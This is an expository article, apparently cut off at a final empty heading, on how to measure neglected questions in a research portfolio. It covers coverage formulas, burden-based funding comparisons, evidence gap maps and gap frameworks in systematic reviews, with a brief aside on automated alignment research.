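# Methods for Measuring Neglected Questions in a Research Portfolio

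## What it means for a research question to be neglected

A research question is neglected when it gets less study than its importance justifies. Research funders, medical reviewers and scholars of science policy have developed several ways to look for such questions, including mapping existing studies, comparing spending with need, and asking doctors, patients or scientists what is missing.

Most quality control in science, including peer review, replication and proof checking, tests whether each existing result is correct. Even if a field published a thousand results and checkers confirmed every one, those results might not address the question that matters most. More checking would not reveal the omission, because checkers can only examine papers that exist. Coverage is a property of the whole collection, and judging it requires comparing the collection with something outside it.

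The difference matters for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. AI agents now do some of this work, and researchers have begun experimenting with automated alignment researchers, agents that propose, run and interpret alignment studies with little human direction. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, which suits the agents now arriving, from choosing what to measure, which is closer to theory and harder to automate because nobody has a dependable signal of progress. If that is right, agents may produce many sound experiments on measures people have already picked, and verifying those experiments would not show whether the measures were the right ones.

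### Portfolio, reference list, coverage and neglect

A research portfolio is all the research that one funder, organisation, field or group of AI systems pays for or carries out. Science policy took the term from finance, by way of corporate research management. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, treat the portfolio as a tool for comparing an organisation's mission with its actual priorities, as shown by where its effort goes. In their account, a portfolio is generally the outcome of many activities that people began for different reasons, so it can easily have gaps that no one chose.

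Finding neglected questions requires a reference list of questions, needs or objects against which to count the research. Coverage is the share of that list that the portfolio addresses. For example, people with a stake in emergency care in the Western Cape, a province of South Africa, had agreed on 26 research questions, and *Mapping the gap* compares these with the region's publications. Five of the questions had no publication that addressed them, directly or indirectly, so coverage was 21 out of 26, or 81%. Yet only 24% of the region's emergency-care research addressed the agreed priorities at all. These percentages are easy to confuse, but the first is a share of the questions and the second is a share of the research, so a portfolio can do well on one and badly on the other.

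Items on a list seldom matter equally, so where weights exist coverage should use them. If *w* is the weight of an item, and *a* is 1 when the portfolio addresses the item and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, the formula gives the 81% above. If the five untouched questions carried half the total weight, it would give 50%. The value of *a* also depends on a judgement that the formula doesn't show, which is whether one small survey is enough to count as addressing a question.

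An item is neglected to the degree that it gets less research than its importance, on a stated measure, would justify. A disease with a hundred studies can be badly neglected if it kills enough people. A question that nobody has studied may not be neglected if it is unimportant.

### How the list and the measure change the answer

Anyone who claims that a question is neglected has therefore chosen a list and a measure of importance, whether or not they say so. With a different list or measure, the question might not count as neglected.

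How neglected a subject appears depends on the reference list used to measure it. *A scoping review on the economic burden of falls among older adults* (Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 33 studies into a grid. Its 17 rows are mostly kinds of cost and cost-effectiveness study (such as hospital stays, care by relatives, and the value for money of exercise programmes), and its four columns are income groups of countries. If the reference list is the rows alone, the studies cover 16 of the 17 items, or 94%. If the list is every pairing of a row with an income group, the same studies cover 28 of 68, or 41%, even counting cells that the reviewers marked as only partly addressed. The longer list seems better here, because low- and middle-income countries bear an estimated 82% of deaths from falls but supplied only three of the studies. Choosing between the lists takes an argument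 like this one, which counting studies cannot provide.

The measure of importance matters as much. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on 29 conditions in 2006 with several measures of the harm they caused. Depression ranked first by disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which estimate the healthy years that people lose to disability or early death, but joint 24th by number of deaths. It had the largest funding shortfall of any condition when measured by DALYs, $719 million, but a funder who counted only deaths would have seen little shortfall.

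Whether a condition looks neglected also depends on how burden is converted into an expected budget. Gillum and colleagues fitted a line through all 29 conditions to estimate what the NIH tended to spend on a given number of DALYs. By that estimate, research on perinatal conditions (those arising around birth) received $297 million more than expected. They then fitted a second model that assigned no money to a condition with no burden and also took hospital stays and charges into account. Under that model, the same research received $194 million less than expected. The expected budget in such a model is what the NIH typically spends on that much illness, so the method can show that depression receives less for its burden than other conditions do, but not that the NIH spends too little on all of them.

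A claim of neglect deserves more trust if it holds under several reasonable measures than if it depends on a particular one. In every model that Gillum and colleagues tried, AIDS received much more funding than expected and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease much less. *Research funding for addressing tobacco-related disease*, an analysis of British spending, suggests a similar pattern in earlier comparisons, where different measures of burden tend to agree about the best- and worst-funded diseases and disagree about those in the middle. The choice of measure can also change how closely a whole portfolio appears to match burden. In *Health Research Funding in Mexico*, Martínez-Martínez, Zaragoza and colleagues (2012) found that public grants there had a correlation of 0.51 with deaths but only 0.33 with DALYs, where 1 would mean that funding and burden ranked the diseases in the same order.

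The measure also depends on a view of what research is for. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) matched 8.6 million papers to diseases and openly stated their "normative principle" that the distribution of research should follow the distribution of disease burden. By that standard, the mismatch roughly halved between 1999 and 2019 because the burden shifted to match the research more closely, while the share of papers on each disease hardly changed. Neglect measured this way can therefore fall even if scientists don't change what they study.

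Other scholars rely on people outside science to judge which research is important. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored, but that social movements or civil society organisations often identify as deserving more work. They judge importance by what those groups say they need, which may not be quantified.

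### Listed gaps, combination gaps and unlisted questions

Gaps also differ in how hard they are to find, and falls can illustrate the whole range.

A listed gap is an item on the reference list with little or no research. The grid by Dharmansyah and colleagues has a row for catastrophic health expenditure, meaning medical bills heavy enough to threaten a household's finances, and all four cells in that row are empty. The reviewers needed only a list and a count to find this gap. The same procedure finds other gaps when the list contains population groups instead of costs. For example, many falls trials under-represent the oldest people, minority ethnic groups and rural populations, according to *Fall Prevention and Geriatric Nursing*.

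A combination gap exists when two topics have each been studied but no study joins them. Three or four studies in the grid examine whether exercise programmes to prevent falls are worth their cost, and others examine falls in Iran, Mexico and India. No study in the grid does both, so the value for money of exercise is blank for every country outside the high-income group. *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention in Older People* includes further examples, such as a lack of trials of digitally delivered exercise among people with dementia or Parkinson's disease. Seventeen rows and four columns make 68 combinations, and adding a third list of ten patient groups would make 680. Most of these would probably be empty and many would interest no one, so one blank cell in a large grid is weak evidence of neglect.

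A question is unlisted if no entry on the reference list, or combination of entries, expresses it. A careful committee drawing up a list for falls research in 1970 might have included fractures, head injuries and deaths, along with causes such as poor eyesight, weak muscles and loose rugs. It would probably have left out the fear of falling. Gagnon and Flint (2003) trace the early work on this fear in *Fear of Falling in the Elderly*. In 1976 Marks and Bebbington described four elderly women who became intensely afraid of falling when they could see no support nearby, and speculated that this was an unrecognised syndrome. In 1982 Murphy and Isaacs described a "post-fall syndrome" in 36 patients, whose anxiety after a fall was so severe that it affected their ability to stand and walk unaided. Lavedán, Viladrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Fear of falling in community-dwelling older adults*,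 date the recognition of the fear as a health problem in its own right to the 1982 paper.

Fear of falling proved to be a large problem. Gagnon and Flint cite surveys in which 33% to 46% of older people who had *not* fallen reported the fear. Up to 70% of those who have it say that they avoid activities because of it, and inactivity wastes muscle and worsens balance, which makes a fall more likely. Whether the fear itself leads to falls is less clear. Lavedán and colleagues followed older people in a Spanish city for two years, and the link disappeared once they allowed for age and sex. Maki, a falls researcher at the University of Toronto, suggested that injuries from falls might turn out to be the "tip of the iceberg". *Fear of Falling* (Lach and Trinitas, 2025) surveyed the subject using 47 review articles. A count against the imaginary list of 1970 would not have shown a gap in this now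 widely studied area.

A question is "unlisted" only in relation to a particular list, and the committee could have used a better one. If it had crossed injuries with psychiatric complaints, it would have had a cell for anxiety and falls, and the fear of falling would have been a combination gap. But the committee would have needed a reason to include psychiatry, and that reason came from clinicians who described a few dozen frightened patients. This raises the suspicion that systematic methods find only the gaps that someone has already imagined.

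### Questions that rightly go unstudied

Finding a gap does not establish neglect, because most unstudied questions, such as whether falls vary with the first letter of the patient's surname, do not deserve study. Even among the gaps that experts write down, few may be priorities. *Emphasis should be placed on identifying and reporting research priorities* cites a count of 62 research gaps in five guidelines on cystic fibrosis, of which the guidelines named only 20% as priorities. The other 80% could still include some real oversights, since a panel can pass over a gap without showing that it is unimportant.

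Some questions matter, but nobody has a workable way to study them. When the US Institute of Medicine advised the NIH on its priorities in 1998, it wanted more attention to disease burden but also recognised scientific opportunity as a proper basis for choosing. Gillum and colleagues accept that funding should not match burden perfectly, partly for this reason. A funder can reasonably wait for a better instrument or theory, but it can be hard to tell whether a question is unanswered because nobody has tried or because nobody can answer it.

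Other questions are already settled. *Are the Norwegian health research investments in line with the disease burden?* raises the possibility that a disease goes on doing great harm, although doctors know how to prevent it, because patients cannot get the treatment. In that case the shortage is of money or trained staff, and another trial of the treatment would be wasted. The paper also notes that a disease may do little harm *because* of past research, so a low burden is poor evidence that the research was excessive. Dechartres and Ravaud (2015), in *Better prioritization to increase research value and decrease waste*, complain that investigators still plan trials where the data already suffice for a decision, while most known gaps stay open despite some 25,000 new randomised trials a year.

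Finally, a question may look neglected because the person counting did not look where the work was done. Another funder may be paying for it, or the results may be unpublished. Reviewers studying whether whole body vibration (standing on a vibrating platform to train muscles and balance) prevents falls in care homes found two trials whose registry entry or conference abstract indicated that they would have data on falls. *Should whole body vibration be used for falls prevention in older people* reports that the reviewers could not obtain the data from either trial. Searches can also miss work published in other languages. Dharmansyah and colleagues searched three databases and accepted only papers in English, and they warn that this may have led them to underestimate the research from poorer countries. If a team in Brazil had costed an exercise programme and published in Portuguese, in a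 journal that only a regional database indexes, its cell in the grid would still be blank.

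## Evidence gap maps

An evidence gap map is a grid that shows how much research exists on each pairing of two things, usually an intervention and an outcome. Its row and column headings serve as the reference list. Reviewers find the relevant studies and place each one in the cells that match it. Readers can then find listed gaps and combination gaps directly by looking for blanks.

Campbell, Tricco and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)*, trace the term "evidence mapping" to a 2003 paper on complementary and alternative medicine. The usual grid of interventions by outcomes came later, from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supports and collects evaluations of development programmes. Its first map, in 2010, covered how agricultural programmes affect health and nutrition. Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues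 (2013), in *Evidence Gap Maps*, set out the method for others to use. The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, has since adopted a similar method.

In a map of existing maps, 3ie (2018) counted 55 completed and 18 under way on development programmes alone. White (2021) reports in *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* that health had the most maps in this count and transport had none.

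### How reviewers build a map

The team first decides which population, interventions, outcomes and kinds of study the map will cover. 3ie's maps include only impact evaluations, which estimate what a programme changed by comparing the results with what would have happened without it, and systematic reviews of such evaluations. Snilstveit and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out research on how programmes are run and on what predicts a problem. Readers therefore can't tell from the map whether such questions have been studied thoroughly or not at all.

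Next the team drafts the framework, which consists of the row and column headings. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most important stage. It recommends adopting an accepted international classification if one exists, and otherwise drawing on the strategy documents of the main agencies and funders, then on project documents or earlier reviews. The headings should cover the whole scope without overlapping, so that each intervention has one obvious place. Ideally, the map has no more than 25 rows and 25 columns.

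The draft then goes to an advisory group of policy makers, practitioners and researchers, and in particular to the map's funder. People who work in a field like to see their own programme named, which adds rows. White and colleagues advise producers to prefer "a few large holes" to "lots of small holes", because a very detailed grid is hard to read and code. The team tests the headings on 20 or 30 studies, revises them and tests them again.

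Because a map's scope is broad, the search is large. White and colleagues expect a team to screen 15,000 to 30,000 records, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical systematic review. The team searches several databases and the reference lists of reviews, and checks registries for ongoing studies.

Snilstveit and colleagues ask for a comprehensive search when a map is meant to inform policy, but allow a lighter one when it is meant to guide research funding. This early advice seems backwards, because a light search is riskier for a funder looking for gaps, where one missed study can make a filled cell look empty. They support lighter searches with a comparison in which a simple search missed no important reference that a much larger search found. That result is reassuring about well-known papers, but less so about the one obscure study that would fill an empty cell. *Insights from search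 summary tables for evidence and gap maps* (Bethel, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers still have little guidance on which databases to search for a map, or how many.

In White's account of the standard method, two people check each record against the inclusion rules, and two people code each study that passes. Coding means assigning the study to its rows and columns and noting details such as its country and design. A second coder is useful because the choice of category can be subjective, and Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* that this choice can introduce bias.

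Many teams then appraise the quality of the systematic reviews, rating their confidence in each as high, medium or low. They often skip this step for individual evaluations because there are too many. Software displays the studies in each cell as bubbles, sized by the number of studies and coloured by study type and confidence rating. Readers can click on a cell to list its studies. A large bubble may represent weak studies, so a question can remain open even where the map shows many of them. Producing a map usually takes 6 to 12 months, and Snilstveit and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least every two years.

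### The food systems map

One of the largest evidence gap maps, *Making the most of existing research* (Storhaug, Lane and colleagues, 2022), covers studies of how food programmes and policies affect nutrition and food security in low- and middle-income countries. Its headings, adapted from the framework of an international expert panel, include 47 interventions and 70 outcomes. The resulting grid has 3,290 cells, more than five times as many as the largest grid that White and colleagues recommend.

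Their searches returned about 144,000 records. After removing duplicates, the team screened 111,641 titles and abstracts and read 10,323 reports in full. They kept 2,477 papers, which described 1,838 separate impact evaluations and 178 systematic reviews, or 2,016 studies in total. To finish in nine months, they usually had one person screen each record and flag doubtful cases, and two people checked only 30% of the full reports. They also accepted only papers in English.

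The studies were heavily concentrated. Researchers measured the effect of fortification (adding vitamins or minerals to food) on people's iron levels in 170 evaluations, and the effect of supplements in another 150. The rows for food packaging, advertising regulations and education about food waste contained no evaluations. Food safety regulations and cold chains, which keep food refrigerated on its way to the shop, had one each. The map also showed where studies had seldom been reviewed together. Agricultural extension, the advice services that many governments provide to farmers, had 112 evaluations but only one systematic review.

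Storhaug and colleagues thought the gaps most worth filling were those where an effect was plausible and governments were already acting. For example, more than 40 countries had introduced taxes on sugary drinks or warning labels on unhealthy food, but researchers had not evaluated their effect on people's weight. Storhaug and colleagues did not think every blank needed filling. They saw no reason to expect breastfeeding support groups to affect the environment, for instance. Some plausible pairings also need no more work because earlier studies have already settled the question.

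The team could not have identified that gap from the grid alone, because they also had to know what governments were doing. Some producers want to add this information to the map. Snilstveit and colleagues suggest laying a map of planned projects over the map of evidence, and Burchett et al. (2024) describe maps that show gaps in practice as well as in research. Either approach would help to distinguish neglected questions from empty cells that do not matter.

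The full and empty rows also reflect what is easy to study. Three-quarters of the evaluations were randomised trials. The most popular interventions, such as supplements, suit trials because researchers can give them to some people and not others and measure the results within months. A country's trade rules are hard to randomise, and the map excluded studies without an experimental or near-experimental design, so other kinds of research on trade rules could not have filled the gap.

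3ie turned this into a "living" map, repeating the search every few months from July 2021. *Food systems and nutrition* (Lane, Storhaug and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team had added 260 evaluations and seven systematic reviews by January 2023. 3ie ran the last search in January 2024, then had no funding to continue, and was still looking for some more than a year and a half later. An outdated map tends to overstate the gaps in evidence, because newer studies may have filled some of them.

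### What an empty cell can mean

The problem of interpreting blank cells is easier to see in a smaller, hypothetical map, in which reviewers count studies of three ways to prevent falls among older people and sort them by three outcomes.

| Intervention | Number of falls | Broken bones | Muscle strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise classes | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Removing trip hazards at home | 11 | 0 | 0 |
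| Reviewing medicines | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The three zeros have different causes. Nobody has tested whether removing trip hazards prevents broken bones, so that cell is a real combination gap. Two teams have tested whether reviewing medicines prevents broken bones, but they published in Portuguese and the reviewers searched only for papers in English. Nobody has a reason to study whether taking up a loose rug strengthens the muscles.

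These differences affect the coverage figure. Six of the nine cells contain studies, so coverage is 67%. Dropping the senseless pairing raises it to six out of eight, or 75%, and finding the two Portuguese studies raises it to seven out of eight, or 88%. The reviewers may make both corrections, because each involves an empty cell that someone can ask about.

Nothing in an evidence gap map prompts its makers to notice an outcome they left out. This grid has no column for the fear of falling, which doctors did not recognise as a problem until 1982. Adding an empty column for it would cut coverage from 88% to 64%, because seven of the eleven cells would then contain studies. Even if ten of the exercise trials had asked people whether they were afraid of falling, the coders would have filed those trials under falls and muscle strength, and readers could not tell from the map that anyone had asked.

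A column headed "other" would include those ten trials. Storhaug and colleagues used several such columns, and the one for diet measures that fitted nowhere else contained about 400 studies, many of which recorded how much of particular foods people ate. A crowded "other" column is a good sign that the headings need splitting, but the column cannot reveal an outcome that nobody has measured.

### Reviews that do not need a fixed grid

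Scoping reviews can also reveal a topic that the reviewers did not expect. Like maps, they survey a broad field, but they usually cover a narrower question and take more detail from each study. Campbell and colleagues explain that reviewers need not fix the categories in advance and can develop them while reading the studies. Reviewers scoping the imaginary exercise trials could therefore have found the fear of falling in ten of them and made it a theme.

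Mapping reviews are closer to gap maps. Reviewers normally choose the codes beforehand, apply them to many studies, record only basic facts about each, and present the results in tables and charts. Khalil and colleagues report that 48% of mapping reviews include a gap map among those charts. A gap map can also stand alone, and its distinguishing feature is an interactive grid whose headings the team chose before coding.

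Campbell and colleagues illustrate the difference between scoping reviews, mapping reviews and gap maps with research on how scholars use a term. In a scoping review, researchers might ask how the term is used. In a mapping review, they might ask how often it appears and in research on which groups. For a gap map, they would ask whether it appears in research on children, adolescents, older people and people with chronic conditions, and the map would have no category for a fifth group.

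Without a framework, reviewers infer the gaps themselves. Campbell and colleagues worry that a team may be "strongly invested" in finding that the gap is the study it already plans to do. A gap map makes that harder because its grid is agreed beforehand, but they accept that it only charts what is known and leaves little room for exploration.

The labels "mapping review" and "gap map" are a poor guide to what a team did. Pollock, Hasanoff and colleagues (2025) say in *Prioritising methodological research questions for scoping reviews, mapping reviews* that the definitions of both are not well established, and they plan to survey about 100 people about which points of method most need settling. Khalil and colleagues found that more than 70% of mapping reviews had no protocol, the written plan that would let a reader check whether the team chose its categories before or after seeing the studies.

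### Whether maps change what gets studied

There is little evidence that gap maps direct research money to where it is most needed, although their producers recommend them for this purpose. No one seems to have compared funders or fields that had a map with similar ones that did not, so the evidence consists of case studies and a before-and-after count.

White's case studies include some decisions that clearly involved a map. IMMANA, a programme that funds research methods for agriculture and nutrition, required applicants to use a map to justify their proposals. A map of homelessness research contained 264 studies, only 21 of them reviews, and the centre that had ordered the map then commissioned three more reviews. The foundation Porticus compared its child protection grants with a map and saw that most of the evidence came from rich countries, while most of its own work was elsewhere.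 It then paid for an evaluation in Africa of a programme that researchers had tested only in the United States.

These examples show that funders can use a map when deciding what to fund, but not how often they do or what they would have done without it. White was head of the Campbell Collaboration at the time and had helped to produce several of the maps. He notes that in every case the sponsor had planned how to use the map before ordering it, so success was especially likely. He reports that a map on disability led to a chain of reviews and influenced the evaluations in a large aid programme. But the British government was already preparing an international summit on disability and two new funds for the subject, so it might have paid for similar research anyway.

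The living food map allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Lane and colleagues list nine interventions as priorities for evaluation, including price controls and taxes, cold chains and food safety regulations. Their counts of the studies that appeared on each after the original map total 15, compared with 56 before. If no study was counted twice, the nine interventions accounted for about 3% of the earlier evaluations and about 6% of the new ones. Supplements and fortification, the rows with the most studies, made up a smaller share of the new evaluations than of the earlier ones.

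That is the direction supporters of maps would hope for, but the numbers are small and there is no comparison group. Lane and colleagues chose the priorities partly for their relevance to current policy, which could have attracted researchers whether or not a map existed. Four of the nine interventions gained no studies, and most of the original priorities remained priorities. However, less than two years passed between the original report and the last search that Lane and colleagues cover, which is too short for a fair test because many evaluations take longer than that to get from a grant application to a published result.

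Fredlund, Thompson Coon and colleagues (2020) at the University of Exeter planned a map of evidence gap maps in *Identification and appraisal of methods and approaches*. They wanted to find out how the producers of these maps involve outsiders, display gaps and make updates, and which of these choices affect how useful a map is. They caution that gaps in their own map may not indicate a need for research.

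Their colleagues Shaw, Briscoe and others have also produced maps for British health and social care policy. In *Working with policy makers to maximise the utility of EGMs* (2023), they describe the process as slow, especially when the policy makers have no focused question in mind. The researchers could not always arrange a map as its users wanted, because the underlying studies did not report the details needed, and they sometimes discovered this only after they had begun mapping. They conclude that researchers need to better understand how maps inform policy. Neither project measured whether a map changed anyone's funding.

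*Mapping the Maps* (Campbell, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined 96 maps available online. One of its aims was to learn how producers evaluate the use of their maps, but the findings it presents concern the maps' quality. About 43% of the maps included no appraisal of the studies, and more than half had no link to an account of their methods, the dates of the search or any plan for updates. A funder looking at a blank in one of those maps could not tell how out of date the map was.

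### Who chooses the rows and columns

Snilstveit and colleagues say that a framework should represent "the universe of important interventions and outcomes" in its field. One criticism is that whoever chooses the headings also decides which gaps the map can show. For the food map, the expert panel's framework included outside forces that shape food systems, such as political and demographic change. Storhaug and colleagues reasonably left these out because they wanted a map of interventions. But the grid has no row for conflict, which Lane and colleagues name as one of three global threats to food security. Users can see how programmes perform in countries at war, but not whether anyone has studied how war affects the food supply.

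Producers reply that they do not choose the headings alone. For a map on climate change, Snilstveit and colleagues drafted the headings from policy documents and academic work, then discussed them individually with people in the field. They next presented the draft to a workshop of funders and policy makers and revised it in response to their comments. The studies also have some influence during piloting, because the team has to reconsider the headings when a study fits under none of them.

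Taking the headings from outside sources is a good answer to the charge that they are arbitrary. It can also reveal bias across a whole literature, as it did in the map on disability, which took its framework from a World Health Organization classification. The reviewers found that most programmes try to change the disabled person, for instance by improving social skills, and few try to change institutions such as schools. If the team had taken its headings from the existing studies, they might have listed only ways to change people, and the team might have seen little wrong with the coverage.

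The reply is weaker as a defence against omissions, partly because of who is consulted. White and colleagues suggest consulting policy makers, practitioners and researchers, with special attention to the funder, and Storhaug and colleagues state that patients and the public had no part in designing the food map. The Exeter teams do ask members of the public for comments, so producers can fix this limitation.

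The preference for broad categories is a deeper problem. When piloting turns up an unforeseen intervention, White and colleagues usually want the team to broaden an existing category rather than add a new one. In the invented grid, reviewers who came across the fear of falling might rename the first column "falls and their effects". That column would already contain 43 entries, so the fear would have a place on the map, but readers still couldn't see that it was neglected. Narrow categories would avoid this but would create thousands of mostly blank cells.

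Researchers also tend to stop revising a map's headings once the map is finished. 3ie kept adding studies to the food map for more than two years, but Lane and colleagues report that the methods dated from 2020 and that changes to the scope were minimal. Stable headings make it possible to track a gap over time, but they also preserve any omission in the original list.

Consultation can add a missing heading only if a participant has already thought of it. A meeting about falls research in 1970 would probably have approved the invented grid without changes.

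## Systematic reviews as records of missing evidence

A cell in an evidence gap map can contain 24 studies of exercise and falls without showing whether exercise prevents falls. To find out, researchers carry out a systematic review, in which they search for every study of one question, select and appraise the studies by rules set in advance, and often combine the results. If the studies do not settle the question, the reviewers can usually say why. Every review from Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of health care, includes a section on the implications for research, so the Cochrane library is also a large record of missing evidence.

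### Turning a question into five parts

Reviewers usually define a question by its population, intervention, comparison, outcome and setting (PICOS), because a question like "Do exercise classes prevent falls?" is too loose to search for. For this example, they might choose people over 65 who live at home (population), a weekly balance class (intervention), no class (comparison), the number of falls in a year (outcome) and community centres (setting). These choices determine which studies the reviewers accept.

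The same five elements can then locate a gap. Suppose the reviewers find 20 good trials of balance classes. If none of them included anyone over 85, there is a gap in the population. If every trial compared the class with no class, there is a gap in the comparison, and a health service still can't tell whether a class works better than a leaflet of home exercises. An evidence gap map of interventions by outcomes uses only two of the five elements, so the 20 trials would fill a cell on the map and readers would see neither gap.

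Few organisations used to record gaps this carefully. Robinson, Saldanha and McKoy, of Johns Hopkins University, contacted 76 organisations that produce reviews and similar assessments, and only seven reported using an explicit framework to identify gaps. The three researchers proposed their own framework in 2011.

### Recording why the evidence falls short

*Framework for identifying research gaps* (2012), a summary by the Canadian public health centre NCCMT, describes a framework in which reviewers state which PICOS elements the evidence does not cover and choose the main reason they could not reach a conclusion. Each of the four possible reasons calls for a different kind of new study.

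| Reason | What the reviewers found | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Too little or imprecise information | No studies, or so few patients that the treatment could be better or worse than the alternative | More or larger studies |
| Biased information | Flaws in the studies that could have distorted their results | Studies with better safeguards |
| Inconsistent information | Studies that disagree, or a single study with nothing to check it against | Repeat studies, or research into why the results differ |
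| Not the right information | Studies that measured the wrong outcome or ended too soon | Studies that measure the outcome of interest for long enough |

A dental researcher in Johannesburg tried the framework on eight reviews he had written with colleagues about glass-ionomer cement, a filling material. The reviews had already recommended further research, but he and his colleagues had not used a systematic framework to decide what to recommend (Mickenautsch, 2012, *Research gaps identified during systematic reviews of clinical trials*).

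One of the reviews concerned patients with deep cavities in their permanent teeth (population). It compared a resin-modified form of the cement (intervention) with calcium hydroxide cement (comparison) in ordinary dental clinics (setting). The outcome was the response of the pulp, the living tissue inside the tooth. Mickenautsch recorded two reasons for the gap. The information was imprecise, because there were too few trials with too few patients. It was also not the right information, because he regarded the pulp's response as a surrogate, a stand-in for the clinical result of interest. A larger trial of the same design would have fixed the imprecision but would still have measured a surrogate.

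Mickenautsch assessed bias separately and more strictly than the framework requires. For example, he wanted evidence that blinding had worked, not just a statement that the researchers had attempted it. Trials on all the topics fell short of this standard, so the deep-cavity question had three of the four problems, including bias. The fourth, inconsistency, appeared in a review of sealants for the grooves in children's teeth, where trials disagreed about whether glass-ionomer or resin protected better against decay. Mickenautsch recorded no gap other than bias for four of the 19 topics in the eight reviews.

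In a larger test, the developers applied the framework to 50 reviews and identified about 600 gaps. *Systematic methods to identify evidence gaps* (Robinson, 2021) reports that these gaps came from 144 review questions. The most common reason for a gap was too little information, followed by inconsistency, the wrong information and bias.

*Framework for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Review* (Robinson, Akinyede and Dutta, 2013) reports comments from seven review centres that also tried the framework. All eight project teams saw advantages over their previous method. One reviewer admitted that without a framework, the research team's own priorities could influence which gaps it reported. But seven teams also saw disadvantages. One applied the framework to every combination of population, setting and treatment in its project and produced more than 1,000 gaps, far too many for experts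 to rank. Another found that the framework did not work for a subject with hardly any research, because the whole question was a gap and there was nothing to break down.

The developers answered that teams should decide beforehand how finely to divide a subject, and that the framework was not meant to rank the gaps. Robinson distinguishes an evidence gap, which stops reviewers from reaching a conclusion, from a research need, which stops patients, doctors or policy makers from making a decision. A gap that affects no decision may not be worth filling. It is also unclear whether recording gaps this way is worth the effort, since *Framework for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Review* leaves the costs and benefits to future research.

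### Reviews that find no studies

Reviewers sometimes complete a search and find no study that meets their inclusion criteria. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) counted 376 such reviews among the 4,320 in Cochrane's database in August 2010, or 8.7%. The share was 27% for cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders and 24% for eyes and vision, but only 2% for musculoskeletal conditions.

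Empty reviews may be less common outside Cochrane. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* examined a sample from 2014 in which 7% of Cochrane reviews were empty, compared with 1% of reviews that were neither from Cochrane nor part of Britain's health technology assessment programme. The Cochrane figure represents only three reviews, so the comparison is rough. Journals may also be reluctant to publish empty reviews. *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing* suggests this as one possible reason it found only 15 in nursing. Few empty reviews have titles that show they are empty, so people looking for gaps can easily miss them.

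An empty review shows that people can pose a question before anyone has done the research to answer it. The question may come from a doctor who has to choose a treatment, for instance, rather than from existing studies. Yaffe and colleagues suggest that some empty reviews may reflect a mismatch between the priorities of researchers and those of health care decision-makers.

A review can be empty even when its question has been studied. Yaffe and colleagues suggest that a review may be empty because the field is new, the question is very specific, or the reviewers set very strict rules about which studies to accept. About three-quarters of the empty reviews listed studies that the reviewers had found and rejected, and one listed 124. Only 88 listed no rejected studies, no studies in progress and none awaiting assessment. Those 88, about 2% of the database, are the most likely to cover questions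 that nobody had studied.

The list of rejected studies is therefore important for measuring neglect, but researchers disagree about how to use it. Yaffe and colleagues describe a dispute in which Lang and colleagues wanted empty reviews to report what the ineligible studies had observed. Green and colleagues objected that conclusions based on such studies could mislead readers. Listing each study with the reason for its rejection would avoid most of this problem, because it would show what research exists without suggesting that the treatment works.

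It is also unclear whether publishing an empty review prompts anyone to do the missing research. In 2010, 28 of the empty reviews were at least ten years old, and only 37 listed a study in progress. But Yaffe and colleagues looked at the database on a single date, so their count left out any review that had once been empty and had since gained a study.

Far more often, reviewers find some evidence but not enough. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 new and updated reviews from one year. In 58% of them, the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or refute an intervention.

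### What reviewers recommend

In *How useful are Cochrane reviews in identifying research needs?*, Clarke, Clarke and Clarke (2007) read the research recommendations in 2,535 Cochrane reviews. Only 3.2% of the reviews stated that further research was unnecessary or not feasible. Most (82%) named an intervention to test, but only 52% named outcomes to measure and 30% named the kind of people to study. Just 17% specified all three, and 12% specified none.

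Clarke and colleagues of the UK Cochrane Centre call the reviews "a rich source of suggestions". That is fair for treatments, since a typical recommendation specifies which one to test, but a funder would often have to guess whom to test it on.

More recent recommendations have some of the same weaknesses. *An evaluation of the recommendations for primary nutrition research addressing noncommunicable disease* (Ruzive, Theunissen and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 Cochrane reviews on nutrition and conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes. Of these, 95% made a recommendation about interventions and 86% about outcomes, but only 30% specified what the intervention should be compared with. Clinical guidelines can be even vaguer. Robinson notes that only one of the 62 gaps in the cystic fibrosis guidelines specified the population, intervention, comparison and outcome.

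Because 148 of the 150 nutrition reviews called for more studies, a funder cannot use that call to choose between subjects. Only 12 mentioned the burden of disease in their recommendations, so most gave little basis for judging whether a gap amounted to neglect.

Little direct evidence shows whether researchers later carry out the studies that reviewers recommend. Some reviews have led quickly to decisive trials, though Clarke and colleagues describe such cases as occasional. Their two examples are a trial that showed the benefits of magnesium sulphate for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and one that showed the harms of corticosteroids after a head injury. *The impact of Cochrane Systematic Reviews*, an evaluation of Cochrane groups with British public funding, concludes only that their reviews "may have influenced" later studies.

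*Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* covers 69 studies of how researchers use earlier evidence. Fifteen found that researchers made little or no use of systematic reviews to justify new studies, and six found the same for designing them. These findings suggest that many researchers start work without checking what evidence is missing. They do not measure how many of the studies recommended in reviews were carried out, because a researcher can use a review without following its recommendations.

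### Trials that continued after the answer was clear

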